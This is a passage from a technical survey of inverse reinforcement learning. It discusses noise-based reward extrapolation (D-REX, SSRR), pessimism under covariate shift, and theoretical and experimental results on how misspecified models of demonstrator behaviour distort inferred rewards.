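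Policies trained on SR-Reward nevertheless did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 100, one training algorithm scored 82.8 with SR-Reward and 84.4 with the true reward on the ant task. In a task where a robot hand hammers a nail, SR-Reward, which is based on visit frequency, led to higher true returns than the true reward did, with 111.5 against 90.5. Training success is therefore a poor measure of how accurate a reward is.

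### Learning a reward from deliberate mistakes

Another approach is to generate bad behaviour on purpose and show it to the algorithm. Brown and colleagues developed D-REX, short for "disturbance-based reward extrapolation". It first clones the demonstrator's policy, then lets the clone act with increasing amounts of noise. At noise level $\varepsilon$, the clone takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise acts normally. D-REX assumes that runs with more noise are worse and trains a neural network on pairs of runs. If $\hat R(\tau)$ is the total predicted reward of run $\tau$, the network treats

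$$P(\tau_j \text{ is better than } \tau_i) = \frac{\exp \hat R(\tau_j)}{\exp \hat R(\tau_i) + \exp \hat R(\tau_j)}$$

as the probability that $\tau_j$ is the better run, and training makes this high when $\tau_j$ has less noise. A new policy then learns from the resulting reward by ordinary reinforcement learning.

Comparisons can correct errors that demonstrations do not rule out. In the corridor, one correctly ranked pair of runs that leave at the same step, one to the left and one to the right, would exclude the reward that misranks the two regions. Brown and colleagues estimate that each random comparison rules out half of the remaining wrong reward functions on average, so seven would rule out more than 99%. This estimate assumes that the comparisons cover the possible rewards evenly. D-REX cannot guarantee that, because all its runs come from noisy versions of one policy. If the clone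 never gets near one of the regions, even with noise, the ranking contains no information about that region.

Brown and colleagues ran experiments on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, using demonstrations from partly trained agents. Each robot had one demonstration and each game had ten. They generated 100 noisy runs per task, with 20 noise levels for the robots and five for the games. They then compared true and predicted returns on the original demonstrations, the noisy runs and a separate set of better runs from agents that had trained for longer. They describe the correlation as relatively strong on most tasks.

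This test is more informative than one on expert trajectories because it includes behaviour both worse and better than the demonstrations. The predicted returns were rescaled to the same range as the true ones before plotting. This is reasonable because a ranking contains no information about the size of a loss, but it hides the kind of error that turned 62.8 into 96.3 in the corridor. Much of the correlation may also come from how easy it is to tell almost random runs from competent ones.

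Policies trained on the D-REX rewards beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. The true return was 2,072 in Hopper, compared with 1,168 for the demonstration, and 973 in HalfCheetah, compared with 188. These figures come from the best of three training runs. In Pong, the trained policy scored −9.5, while the demonstrations averaged 3.7. In Q*bert, it scored over 22,000 by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

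Brown and colleagues also prove a condition under which a policy is certain to beat the demonstrator:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\text{demonstrations}) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the true reward, $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the new policy's feature totals are from those of $\pi^*$, and $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state. Such a guarantee is demanding because its last term counts errors even in states that neither policy visits. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an off-path error of 0.9, that term equals 180, while a policy that earns at most 1 per step can't have a return above 100.

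### When more noise does not mean worse behaviour

D-REX works only if noise lowers the true return. In support of this, Brown and colleagues calculate how many suboptimal actions a noisy clone takes. If the clone picks the best of $|A|$ actions with probability $\beta$ (which has nothing to do with the Boltzmann $\beta$), the chance of a suboptimal action at each step is

$$p_\varepsilon = (1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\frac{|A|-1}{|A|}$$

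This rises with $\varepsilon$ only if $\beta$ is greater than $1/|A|$, meaning the clone does better than random choice. The calculation uses the same $\beta$ for every state. A real clone may be reliable in most states but consistently wrong in a few, where noise helps. For example, a robot that has learned to wait for ever in the middle of a corridor gets no reward, but an occasional random step could get it moving again.

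The formula also treats all wrong actions as equally harmful. In *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) object that the drop in performance may be random, depending on whether the noise affects vital states. They add that noisy runs may cover only some kinds of bad behaviour. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also warns that performance may not decline steadily as noise increases in more complex domains.

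Even when noise lowers the average return, many noisier runs still earn more than less noisy ones. In the 100-step corridor where a mistake ends all reward, the average return is 62.8 with a 1% error rate and 42.5 with a 2% error rate. But if we take one run at each rate, the run with the lower error rate has the lower return 31% of the time, and D-REX would label all these pairs incorrectly. The network can average out such errors if they are random, but not if noise systematically improves behaviour in some part of the environment. In Brown and colleagues' tests, average performance fell almost steadily as noise increased, so the assumption that more noise means lower return seems reasonable for the tasks they chose.

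*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) introduces a successor called SSRR, which models how performance changes with the amount of noise instead of using only the order of the noise levels. The learned reward had a correlation of about 0.95 with the true reward, compared with about 0.75 for earlier work, and policies trained on it improved on the demonstrations by about 200%. The researchers also used SSRR to train a table tennis robot that significantly outperformed its human demonstrator. Chen and colleagues replaced SSRR's random noise with more systematic ways of making trajectories worse and found a similar or better correlation with the true reward, so random noise is not essential to this approach.

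### Covariate shift and pessimism

Covariate shift means that a model receives different inputs from those it was trained on. It causes the compounding errors of behaviour cloning, but in IRL it can also affect the learned reward. *Imitating the Imperfect* points out that D-REX learns a reward and then trains a policy on it without further corrections, so the policy may reach states missing from the training data. If the reward network overestimates the reward in one of these states, reinforcement learning will tend to steer the policy towards it. SSRR uses Noisy-AIRL, a modified form of AIRL, to make its reward more robust to the covariate shift that the added noise causes.

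Algorithms such as AIRL and f-IRL reduce the problem by updating the reward while the policy trains. If the policy finds a state with an undeserved high reward, its next trajectories will include that state, so the algorithm can lower the reward there. But this takes a lot of exploration. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a tree in which the agent goes left or right at every step and the expert always goes left. Partway through training, the learned reward may also give a high value to some random endpoint. To find it, the learner may have to search the whole tree, which has more than a million endpoints after 20 decisions.

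They remedy this by giving the learner pessimistic, or low, value estimates for anything outside the available data. After each update of the reward, they train the policy with offline reinforcement learning, which is designed to learn from fixed recordings without drifting away from them. They train it on both the expert's recordings and the learner's own earlier attempts, so the learner stays near the expert's states but still practises recovering from its mistakes. In four simulated robot tasks, one version of this method reached 90% of the expert's return in 48 to 107 rounds, while a comparable method without pessimism needed 92 to 597. Other versions were slower than the non-pessimistic method on some tasks.

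Wu and colleagues also tested their method with 1% of actions made random, much as in the 100-step corridor. On HalfCheetah, it achieved up to 107% of the expert's return, compared with 100% for the method without pessimism and 78% for behaviour cloning. Pessimism was therefore not necessary for coping with the random actions. Training in states the learner itself reaches seems more important, since both IRL methods did this and cloning did not. The random actions were part of the environment during training, so the test does not show how these policies would respond to a fault that first appears afterwards.

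Pessimism makes a policy less likely to exploit an error in the reward, but it does not correct the error. In the tree example, Wu and colleagues give actions outside the data a value of $-1/(1-\gamma)$, which is −100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. If someone used such values to monitor a robot in the corridor, straying left or right would look equally disastrous. The values would no longer rank the two regions in the wrong order, but a deviation on the last step, which lowers the return by at most 1, would look as bad as one on the first.

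Staying close to the expert can also be a mistake. Wu and colleagues note that a learner that cannot reproduce the expert's policy may have to reach the same goal by a different route. If a robot is too wide for the expert's corridor, for example, its only route to the door may pass through states that a pessimistic method trains it to avoid.

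## Small changes in observed behaviour that reverse the inferred reward

A deviation in the demonstrator's behaviour changes the inferred reward, and in the worst case a tiny deviation reverses the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate proved that this can happen under the standard noisy behavioural models, and Hong and colleagues proved a related result for finite data sets. How worrying these results are depends on how the counterexamples work.

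### A slight preference between two actions

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions in an environment with a single state. The true reward is 0.01 for the first action and −0.01 for the second, and the agent is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$. It takes the first action with probability

$$\frac{e^{0.01}}{e^{0.01} + e^{-0.01}} = 0.505$$

Swapping the rewards of the two actions would change the probability of choosing the first action from 0.505 to 0.495. The policies before and after the swap differ in one choice in a hundred, and the KL divergence between them is 0.0002. But the original and swapped reward functions rank all policies in opposite orders, so the STARC distance between them is 1, the largest possible.

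An algorithm given the exact policy and the right behavioural model would rank the two actions correctly. But if the agent also has a slight habit of picking whichever option is on the right, and therefore takes the first action 49.5% of the time, the algorithm infers that the agent prefers the second action. The inferred reward fits the behaviour perfectly, and more data would not help, because the habit affects all of it.

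Limited data can cause the same error even when the agent has no habit. With 10,000 observed choices, the standard error of the first action's observed share is about 0.005, so its true share of 0.505 is one standard error above a half. In about 16% of such data sets, the agent takes the first action less than half the time and the algorithm reverses the reward. Reducing that risk to 2.5% requires about 38,000 observations, or 3.8 million if both rewards are ten times closer to zero.

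An obvious remedy is to rule out very small rewards, for example by requiring every reward function to have the same Euclidean length. This doesn't work:

| Rewards for the two actions | Euclidean length | Probability of the first action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and −0.01 | 0.014 | 0.505 |
| −0.01 and 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.495 |
| 1.01 and 0.99 | 1.414 | 0.505 |
| 0.99 and 1.01 | 1.414 | 0.495 |

With only one state, potential shaping adds the same constant to every reward. Adding 1 makes the reward function a hundred times longer but doesn't change the agent's behaviour or the policy ordering. The last two reward functions have the same length but are a STARC distance of 1 apart.

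### What counts as a robust behavioural model

In an earlier analysis of misspecification, Skalse and Abate treated a learned reward as either equivalent to the true one or wrong. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises their result as showing that an incorrect behavioural model almost always produces an incorrect reward. Even a negligible error counts as incorrect under this standard, so the result does not show that the errors are large. Skalse and Abate's 2024 work measures the size of the error, so a behavioural model can be acceptable if the error it produces is small.

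As before, the demonstrator turns the true reward into a policy by a rule $g$, and the algorithm assumes a rule $f$. Let $d$ be a distance between rewards. The model $f$ is $\varepsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ if it meets four conditions:

1. Whenever $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, the distance $d(R_1,R_2)$ is at most $\varepsilon$. An algorithm that infers $R_1$ from a demonstrator whose true reward is $R_2$ is therefore off by at most $\varepsilon$.
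2. Whenever $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, the distance is again at most $\varepsilon$, so the algorithm would also be accurate if its model were right. Without this condition, a model could pass only because the demonstrator's errors happened to avoid its blind spots.
3. Every policy that $g$ produces is one that $f$ can produce. Otherwise the algorithm might observe behaviour that no reward explains, and the outcome would depend on how it coped.
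4. The two rules differ for at least one reward, since otherwise there is no misspecification.

The assumption that the expert is perfectly optimal fails this test even when the expert doesn't deviate from it. Rewards can order the policies in a finite environment in infinitely many ways, but there are only finitely many combinations of optimal actions, so some rewards that order policies differently must lead to the same optimal behaviour. For example, the corridor robot walks to the door whether the penalty for a fall is 1 or 100. Skalse and Abate prove that, unless the environment has only one state and two actions, there is an error level below which the optimality model is not robust to any misspecification.

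To study small deviations, they define a $\delta$-perturbation of $f$. This is any different rule $g$ whose policy is always within $\delta$ of the one that $f$ predicts:

$$d^\Pi\big(f(R), g(R)\big) \le \delta \quad \text{for every reward } R$$

Here $d^\Pi$ is a distance between policies, such as the Euclidean distance between their action probabilities. The model is $\varepsilon$-robust to $\delta$-perturbation if it is $\varepsilon$-robust to every such $g$ whose policies the model can also produce. The definition covers any bias that changes behaviour only slightly. Skalse and Abate also intend it to cover sampling error, because a policy estimated from recordings usually differs slightly from the real one.

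### Robustness and separation

A behavioural model is $\varepsilon/\delta$-separating if rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart:

$$d(R_1,R_2) > \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d^\Pi\big(f(R_1), f(R_2)\big) > \delta$$

Skalse and Abate prove that a model is $\varepsilon$-robust to $\delta$-perturbation if and only if it is $\varepsilon/\delta$-separating.

Suppose the model separates, and the algorithm infers $R_h$ from a perturbed demonstrator with true reward $R^*$. The inferred reward explains the observed policy, so $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$. The observed policy is also within $\delta$ of $f(R^*)$, because $g$ is a $\delta$-perturbation. Therefore $f(R_h)$ and $f(R^*)$ are at most $\delta$ apart, and separation implies that $R_h$ and $R^*$ are at most $\varepsilon$ apart.

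Suppose the model does not separate. Then two rewards, $R_1$ and $R_2$, are more than $\varepsilon$ apart but have policies within $\delta$ of each other. Consider a demonstrator who behaves exactly as the model predicts, except that someone with reward $R_1$ follows the policy for $R_2$ and vice versa. This demonstrator is a $\delta$-perturbation, yet the algorithm infers $R_2$ when the true reward is $R_1$, an error of more than $\varepsilon$.

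A simple habit can produce half of the swap. The agent that habitually picks the option on the right prefers the first action but behaves as the model predicts for someone who prefers the second.

### Why no continuous model separates

A behavioural model is continuous if a small enough change in a reward function's values produces only a small change in the policy. Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy are both continuous. Skalse and Abate prove that, with STARC as the distance between rewards, no continuous model is $\varepsilon/\delta$-separating for any $\varepsilon$ below 1 and any $\delta$ above 0. The result holds for Euclidean distance between policies and for any other policy distance that becomes small whenever the Euclidean distance does. Since STARC distances never exceed 1, the only guarantee left is that the inferred reward is within distance 1 of the true reward,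 which holds for any two rewards.

The proof generalises the two-action example. It takes any reward $R$ under which some policies are better than others, and multiplies it by a small positive number $\kappa$. The rewards $\kappa R$ and $-\kappa R$ rank all policies in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1 for every $\kappa$. Their Euclidean distance is $2\kappa\lVert R \rVert_2$, which shrinks to zero as $\kappa$ does. By continuity, the policies that the two rewards produce also get closer, and for a small enough $\kappa$ they are less than $\delta$ apart.

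The same argument works if every reward must have some fixed length $c$. Let $R$ be at right angles to all rewards that make every policy equally good, and let $R_\Phi$ be a potential-shaping term. The two rewards are now $R_\Phi + \kappa R$ and $R_\Phi - \kappa R$. They have the same length by Pythagoras' theorem, and we can scale $R_\Phi$ to make that length $c$. Shaping doesn't affect the policy ordering, so the two rewards still order policies in opposite ways. In the example, $R_\Phi$ was the reward of 1 for both actions.

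The proof uses only the continuity of the behavioural model, so the result also applies to more realistic models if they are continuous. The same is true of models learned from data, which *Supervised Reward Inference* presents as the alternative to assumed ones. A discontinuous model isn't necessarily better. In the two-action example, a perfectly optimal agent switches from always taking one action to always taking the other as soon as its preference changes, so the two opposite rewards are easy to tell apart. In larger environments, however, the optimality model has the ambiguity described above.

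### Changing the demonstrator only at the recorded actions

Hong and colleagues start from a fixed data set. Their algorithm chooses the reward parameters $\theta$ under which its assumed model makes the recorded actions most likely. They prove that, for any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model, any data set and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a demonstrator policy with three properties. Its worst-case policy divergence from the assumed model is below $\varepsilon$. Every action in the data set is the demonstrator's most likely action in that state, a condition meant to exclude data sets that mislead only because they happen to contain rare actions. And the error in the inferred parameters satisfies

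$$\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert_2^2 > \tfrac{1}{2} \sup_{\theta,\theta'} \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert_2^2$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred value and $\theta^*$ the true one. In words, the squared error is more than half the largest possible.

The constant in the theorem's inequality is slightly too strong. If $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1 and the algorithm infers 0.5, the squared error cannot exceed 0.25, but the inequality requires it to be more than 0.5. The construction supports an unsquared error of about half the largest possible, because an inferred value cannot be close to both ends of the range. The corrected theorem is almost as pessimistic as the original.

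Hong and colleagues give the demonstrator a true value $\theta^*$ far from the one the algorithm infers. The demonstrator follows the assumed model for $\theta^*$ almost everywhere, but has a narrow spike of extra probability at each recorded action. The algorithm's model does not include the spikes, so the algorithm still infers the wrong value. With $n$ recorded actions and spikes of width $w$, the changed region has a total width of at most $nw$, and the divergence is at most proportional to $nw$. Narrowing the spikes therefore brings the demonstrator as close to the model as desired without reducing the error in the inferred reward.

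They illustrate this with a single state and actions between 0 and 1. The reward for action $a$ is $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$, which favours small actions when $\theta$ is near 0 and large actions when it is near 1. Suppose the data set contains one action, 0.99. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers a $\theta$ near 1. The demonstrator's true $\theta$ is near 0, but their probability density in a tiny window around 0.99 is a billion times higher than the model predicts. If the window is $10^{-13}$ wide, the divergence between the demonstrator's behaviour and the model is only about 0.001, but the error in the inferred $\theta$ is almost as large as its whole range.

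This case is contrived, because the demonstrator picks an action inside the window only about 6 times in 100,000. The density peaks at 0.99, but almost all of the demonstrator's choices are elsewhere. Given another 1,000 actions from the same demonstrator, the algorithm would almost certainly infer a $\theta$ close to 0, which is correct.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They call the construction adversarial, because it biases the demonstrator at exactly the actions in the data set, and they consider it unlikely in practice. They also note that actions very similar to the recorded ones are improbable under the spiked policy, which is odd for a person steering a car or a robot arm. The assumption behind their stability theorem excludes such spikes.

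Their theorem fixes the data first and then designs a demonstrator to match, whereas in reality the demonstrator comes first. Skalse and Abate's counterexample doesn't depend on fitting the demonstrator to the data. It works with two actions, where a narrow spike is impossible and any extra probability for one action has to come from the other. It also holds with unlimited data, since they assume that the algorithm is given the demonstrator's exact policy.

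Bayesian statistics has a similar instability. Hong and colleagues cite Owhadi and colleagues, who showed in 2015 that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, and Sprungk, who showed in 2020 that inference is stable under a different measure of the distance between models.

### How much is at stake

The agent in the two-action example is nearly indifferent between the actions, since a policy that always takes the wrong one loses only 0.02 per choice. This loss is tiny in absolute terms, but it is 100% of the range of possible returns, and STARC measures errors relative to that range. Skalse and Abate accept that their notion of regret is quite strong, and suggest that a more permissive distance might allow weaker guarantees.

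*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the more relaxed view. It assumes a noisy expert whose behaviour fits a reward close but not identical to the true one, and concludes that the learned reward then transfers to new environments about as well as the expert does, apart from the usual estimation error. The agent with the habit fits this description, because the reversed reward is only 0.028 from the true one in Euclidean distance. A noisy learner that reproduces the agent's 49.5% loses 0.0002 per choice compared with the agent's behaviour without the habit. But a learner that maximises the inferred reward without noise always takes the second action. It loses 0.02 compared with one that maximises the true reward, a hundred times the noisy learner's loss.

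A Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ measures rewards relative to the agent's noise, so under this model near-random behaviour implies that the agent has almost no preference. That inference can be badly wrong. Someone who cannot read the labels on two bottles, one of medicine and one of poison, will choose almost at random but still care a great deal about the outcome.

A better reason for optimism is that the inferred reward reverses completely only if the agent's policy is close to what the model predicts for someone with no preferences. Under Boltzmann rationality, that means choosing almost uniformly at random in every state. Most experts whose behaviour is worth recording choose far less randomly. Suppose the agent faces a second decision as often as the first, with rewards of 1 and −1. Reversing only the first decision now gives a STARC distance of 0.01, because the second decision dominates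 the comparison.

### Rare slips by an expert with strong preferences

Large errors are also possible when the expert has strong preferences, although the ordering does not reverse completely. Consider again the robot that makes a single decision, with a reward of 10 for the door, 0 for staying put and −100 for stepping off the edge. With $\beta = 1$, the Boltzmann model predicts that it practically never steps off. Suppose the expert who controls the robot occasionally slips, and the algorithm treats the slips as choices. The algorithm can calculate the reward for falling from the action frequencies:

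$$R(\text{fall}) = 10 - \log\frac{\pi(\text{door})}{\pi(\text{fall})}$$

The results, with the other two rewards held at 10 and 0, are:

| How often the expert slips | Inferred reward for falling | STARC distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 60,000 decisions | −1 | 0.43 |
| Once in 1,000 decisions | 3.1 | 0.59 |
| Once in 100 decisions | 5.4 | 0.69 |

One slip in 60,000 decisions reduces the inferred penalty from 100 to 1. With one slip in 1,000, the inferred reward is higher for falling than for staying put. The door remains the best choice throughout, but using the reward to decide whether a malfunctioning robot should stop or keep moving could be disastrous.

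This example avoids both weaknesses of the earlier ones. A fall matters a great deal to the expert, and nobody designed the slips to fit a particular data set. The error arises because the model gives an action almost zero probability, so any slip looks like strong evidence that the action isn't so bad. Few data sets are large enough to reveal a slip rate of one in 60,000, but a rate of one in 100 is easy to observe.

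### Restricting the possible rewards

Skalse and Abate concede that their counterexample for tiny rewards is "not too concerning by itself", since neither a real agent nor a learning algorithm is likely to have such a reward. In their longer paper, they add that the perturbation theorem is their only negative result about misspecification that assumptions about the true reward alone could rule out. Their results on errors in the discount rate or the dynamics do not depend on an unusual true reward.

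One reply to the worst-case objection is to consider only a set of plausible rewards. A guarantee that holds for all rewards also holds for any smaller set, provided the demonstrator still differs from the model on that set, but a counterexample may rely on rewards that the set excludes. The restriction is safe only if the set contains the true reward and the algorithm never returns a reward outside it.

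Only some restrictions on the reward prevent this reversal. Fixing the reward's length does not, as the example with rewards 1.01 and 0.99 showed. Sparsity alone does not either. If only one of the two actions can have a non-zero reward, that reward could still be 0.02 for either action, and the probability of the first action would again be 0.505 in one case and 0.495 in the other. If the designer also knows that the non-zero reward is exactly 1, these probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27, and a small deviation can no longer make one reward look like the other.

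A more general solution is to require the size of $c(R)$, the canonicalised reward in the STARC calculation, to lie between a positive minimum and a finite maximum. In a finite environment, the Boltzmann and MCE models are then separating for every $\varepsilon > 0$, with some positive $\delta$ that depends on $\varepsilon$. This is because these models map different canonicalised rewards to different policies, and a continuous one-to-one map on a closed and bounded set has a continuous inverse. Policies that are close enough together must therefore come from similar rewards.

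The minimum excludes near-indifference, and the maximum keeps the probability of a bad action from getting too close to zero. But the guarantee may be too weak to be useful. If the allowed range includes penalties of both 1 and 100 for the falling robot, keeping the STARC error below 0.4 requires a $\delta$ too small to allow even one slip in 60,000 decisions.

The guarantee also assumes that some permitted reward explains the observed policy exactly. Suppose the rewards of the two actions must differ by at least 0.2, so the agent takes its preferred action at least 55% of the time. If a habit lowers this share from 55% to 49%, no permitted reward fits the behaviour. An algorithm that picks the closest match will choose a reward that predicts 45%, which reverses the inferred preference. The formal definition excludes such cases by requiring that the model can produce every observed policy.

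### Replacing the worst case with a probability

Skalse and Abate also describe a probabilistic version of their analysis. If the true reward comes from a known distribution, one can choose a set of likely rewards that contains it with probability 95%. If the behavioural model is $\varepsilon$-robust on this set, and the algorithm returns a reward from the set whenever one fits, then the error is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least 95%. They suggest using sets of simple or sparse rewards, provided the algorithm also favours such rewards, and leave more specific results to future work.

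The two-action example illustrates what such results could look like. Suppose the difference between the two rewards follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a habit shifts one choice in a hundred from the preferred action to the other. The habit can reverse the inferred preference only if the true difference is less than about 0.04, which has a probability of about 3%. The average loss is also very small, because reversals occur only when the two actions are almost equally good.

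If the standard deviation is 0.1 instead, the probability of a reversal rises to 31%. The habit is the same in both cases, so the risk depends on how strong the agent's preferences usually are compared with its noise. Recordings of a single agent cannot establish this distribution, so anyone relying on a probabilistic guarantee needs other evidence of it.

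## When the error in the inferred reward stays small

Complete reversals require a nearly indifferent expert, and the spiked demonstrator requires a data set that misrepresents its behaviour. Hong and colleagues looked for conditions that exclude such cases. Their stability theorem states that if action probabilities respond to the reward in a sufficiently regular way, the squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the weighted policy divergence.

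### Log-concavity and the stability theorem

Suppose the designer knows the form of the reward function but not its parameters $\theta$, such as the reward for reaching a goal. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the logarithm of the probability that a policy model gives to action $a$ in state $s$. The model is strongly log-concave with constant $c > 0$ if, for every state, every action and every pair of parameter values,

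$$\ell(\theta') - \ell(\theta) \le (\theta' - \theta)^\top \nabla \ell(\theta) - \frac{c}{2}\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert_2^2$$

(The paper prints the gradient term with the opposite sign.) The log-probability of an action, plotted against $\theta$, must bend downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $c$, so it can't have two separate peaks.

Hong and colleagues explain the idea with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, increasing the reward for chocolate will never make them switch to vanilla. More generally, an action that has become less attractive as the parameter rises must not become attractive again as it rises further.

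They give a simple navigation task where this fails, even though it sounds natural. In the centre of a 3 × 3 grid, going up is the best action when $\theta$ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. An observer who sees someone go up can't tell whether $\theta$ is low or high, and a slight change in behaviour could move the best-fitting $\theta$ from one end of the range to the other.

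Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameter, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, $\pi^*$ the demonstrator's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the algorithm's model of it. The theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert_2^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*) \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\right]$$

where the expectation on the left is over data sets and the one on the right is over the states the demonstrator visits.

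With unlimited data, the proof is short. The algorithm chooses $\tilde\theta$, the value of $\theta$ that minimises $L(\theta)$, the average of $-\log \tilde\pi(a \mid s;\theta)$ over the demonstrator's choices. $L$ is never below the average entropy of the demonstrator's own policy, and at $\theta^*$ it exceeds that entropy by the weighted policy divergence. So $L(\theta^*) - L(\tilde\theta)$ is at most the divergence. Because $L$ has its minimum at $\tilde\theta$ and curves upwards with strength $c$, the difference is also at least $\frac{c}{2}\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert_2^2$. Combining the two bounds gives the theorem.

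This version of the proof needs log-concavity only for the algorithm's model, whereas Hong and colleagues assume it for the demonstrator as well. It also needs the curvature condition to hold only on average over the visited states. This helps a lot in practice, because no model can meet the condition in a state where $\theta$ does not affect the choice.

The theorem covers only the error that a wrong behavioural model causes. It assumes that the right model would recover the true parameter uniquely from the data, which leaves out both ambiguity and sampling error. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this uniqueness assumption. They also call strong log-concavity a rather opaque condition and note that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it holds in typical cases.

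### How much the bound guarantees

The bound can be quite tight for an agent with weak preferences, such as the one choosing between two actions. Let $\theta$ be the difference between the actions' rewards, known to lie between −1 and 1. Under a Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, the curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the first action. The smallest curvature in this range is about 0.197, which we use as $c$. The agent's habit lowered its share of first actions from 50.5% to 49.5%, a divergence of 0.0002, and changed the inferred $\theta$ from 0.02 to −0.02. The squared error is 0.0016, just below the theorem's limit of 0.0020.

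The inferred preference is still reversed, because the theorem limits only how far the parameter moves, and a small move is enough to change its sign.

For an expert with strong preferences, the bound can be useless. In the example of the robot that chooses between the door, staying put and a fall, let $\theta$ be the reward for falling, between −100 and −1. The curvature is then roughly the probability of a fall, which is about $10^{-48}$ at $\theta = -100$, so the factor $2/c$ is about $10^{48}$. One slip in 60,000 decisions can therefore change the inferred penalty from 100 to 1 without contradicting the theorem.

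Hong and colleagues also derive limits on the divergence for two familiar biases. One is a wrong belief about how the environment works. For example, people tend to underestimate inertia and overestimate their control over random events. Let $\Delta_P$ be the largest total difference, over all states and actions, between the transition probabilities the demonstrator believes in and those the algorithm assumes. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and rewards no larger than $R_{\max}$, the weighted policy divergence is at most

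$$\frac{2|\mathcal{A}|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

The other bias is short-sightedness, where the demonstrator discounts the future at a rate $\gamma^*$ that differs from the assumed rate $\tilde\gamma$. Here the limit is

$$\frac{2|\mathcal{A}|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

Both limits shrink to zero as the bias does, but slowly. With 4 actions, a maximum reward of 1 and discount rates of 0.9 and 0.89, the second limits the divergence to about 7.3. To reach that divergence, a demonstrator would have to always take an action that has a probability of one in 1,400 under the model. By comparison, in cell 1 of the five-cell corridor, the same difference in discount rate changes a Boltzmann-rational robot's share of forward steps from 65.8% to 66.6%, a divergence of about 0.0001. To limit the squared reward error, we still have to multiply 7.3 by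 $2/c$.

### Experiments with biased demonstrators

The formal limits are so loose that the experiments are better evidence of how large the errors usually are. Hong and colleagues began with three gridworlds of 8 × 4 cells. The agent earns an unknown reward $\theta$ for reaching a goal, gets nothing if it falls into lava, and can instead take a reward of 1 at a "waypoint". It moves in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The three worlds differ in where the waypoint is. The true value of $\theta$ was 3, and the algorithm searched 64 values between 1 and 4. They calculated the visited states exactly, so there was no sampling error.

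In one set of tests, the demonstrator underestimated the chance of an unintended move, so it headed for the distant goal more readily than it should have. In another, it discounted the future too heavily and preferred the nearby waypoint. In both, the algorithm assumed an unbiased, noisily rational demonstrator. The reward error rose with the weighted policy divergence, but less than proportionally. In one world, both the error and the divergence rose especially fast as the demonstrator's belief got worse, which makes the divergence a better predictor of the error than the size of the false belief.

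The formulas would have helped little here. With five actions, a reward of 3 and a discount rate of 0.98, if the chance of an unintended move is off by one percentage point, they show only that the divergence is at most 1,500.

The next tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, as a fraction of the screen's width. Some demonstrators misjudged how much sideways acceleration a unit of power produces, and so used too little power to reach the pad. Others were still learning, which Hong and colleagues simulated by stopping training early. They ran the inference on ten data sets of 10,000 observations each. Again, when the divergence was small, so was the error.

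Finally, they recorded ten people playing a simplified version of the game and trained a single policy to imitate them. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The demonstrator stayed fixed while the algorithm's model varied from a near-optimal player to the imitation policy itself, with mixtures in between. The closer the model was to the imitation policy, the smaller the reward error. In a reversed version of the test, with a fixed near-optimal model, the error grew as the demonstrator became more human.

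These results count against the idea that any small error in the model ruins the inference, but the tests were fairly easy. Each one involved inferring a single number in an otherwise known reward function. In the human test, the model improved by incorporating the policy that produced the data, whereas a psychologist's improved theory of human players might correct one bias and leave another unchanged. Also, an error that grows less than proportionally with the divergence grows fastest near zero, so small deviations cause the most error for their size.

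### Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, had earlier compared a wider range of biases, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and overconfidence about one's control over events. They simulated each bias by altering one part of the equation that an optimal planner solves. They used simulations because nobody can assign a bias to a real person, or check an inferred reward against what that person wants.

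Their main test used 20 random environments with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible reward functions. They scored each inference by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward. Ignoring the behaviour and treating all 64 rewards as equally likely scores 4.16.

When the algorithm knew the bias, irrational behaviour was often more informative than rational behaviour. Every type of bias except the one based on loss aversion had at least one setting that improved the inference. A driving simulation shows why. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic almost the same way under all four rewards tested, so the behaviour revealed almost nothing about the reward. The log loss was 1.383, compared with 1.386 for guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if the reward put enough weight on speed,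 and the log loss dropped to 0.690.

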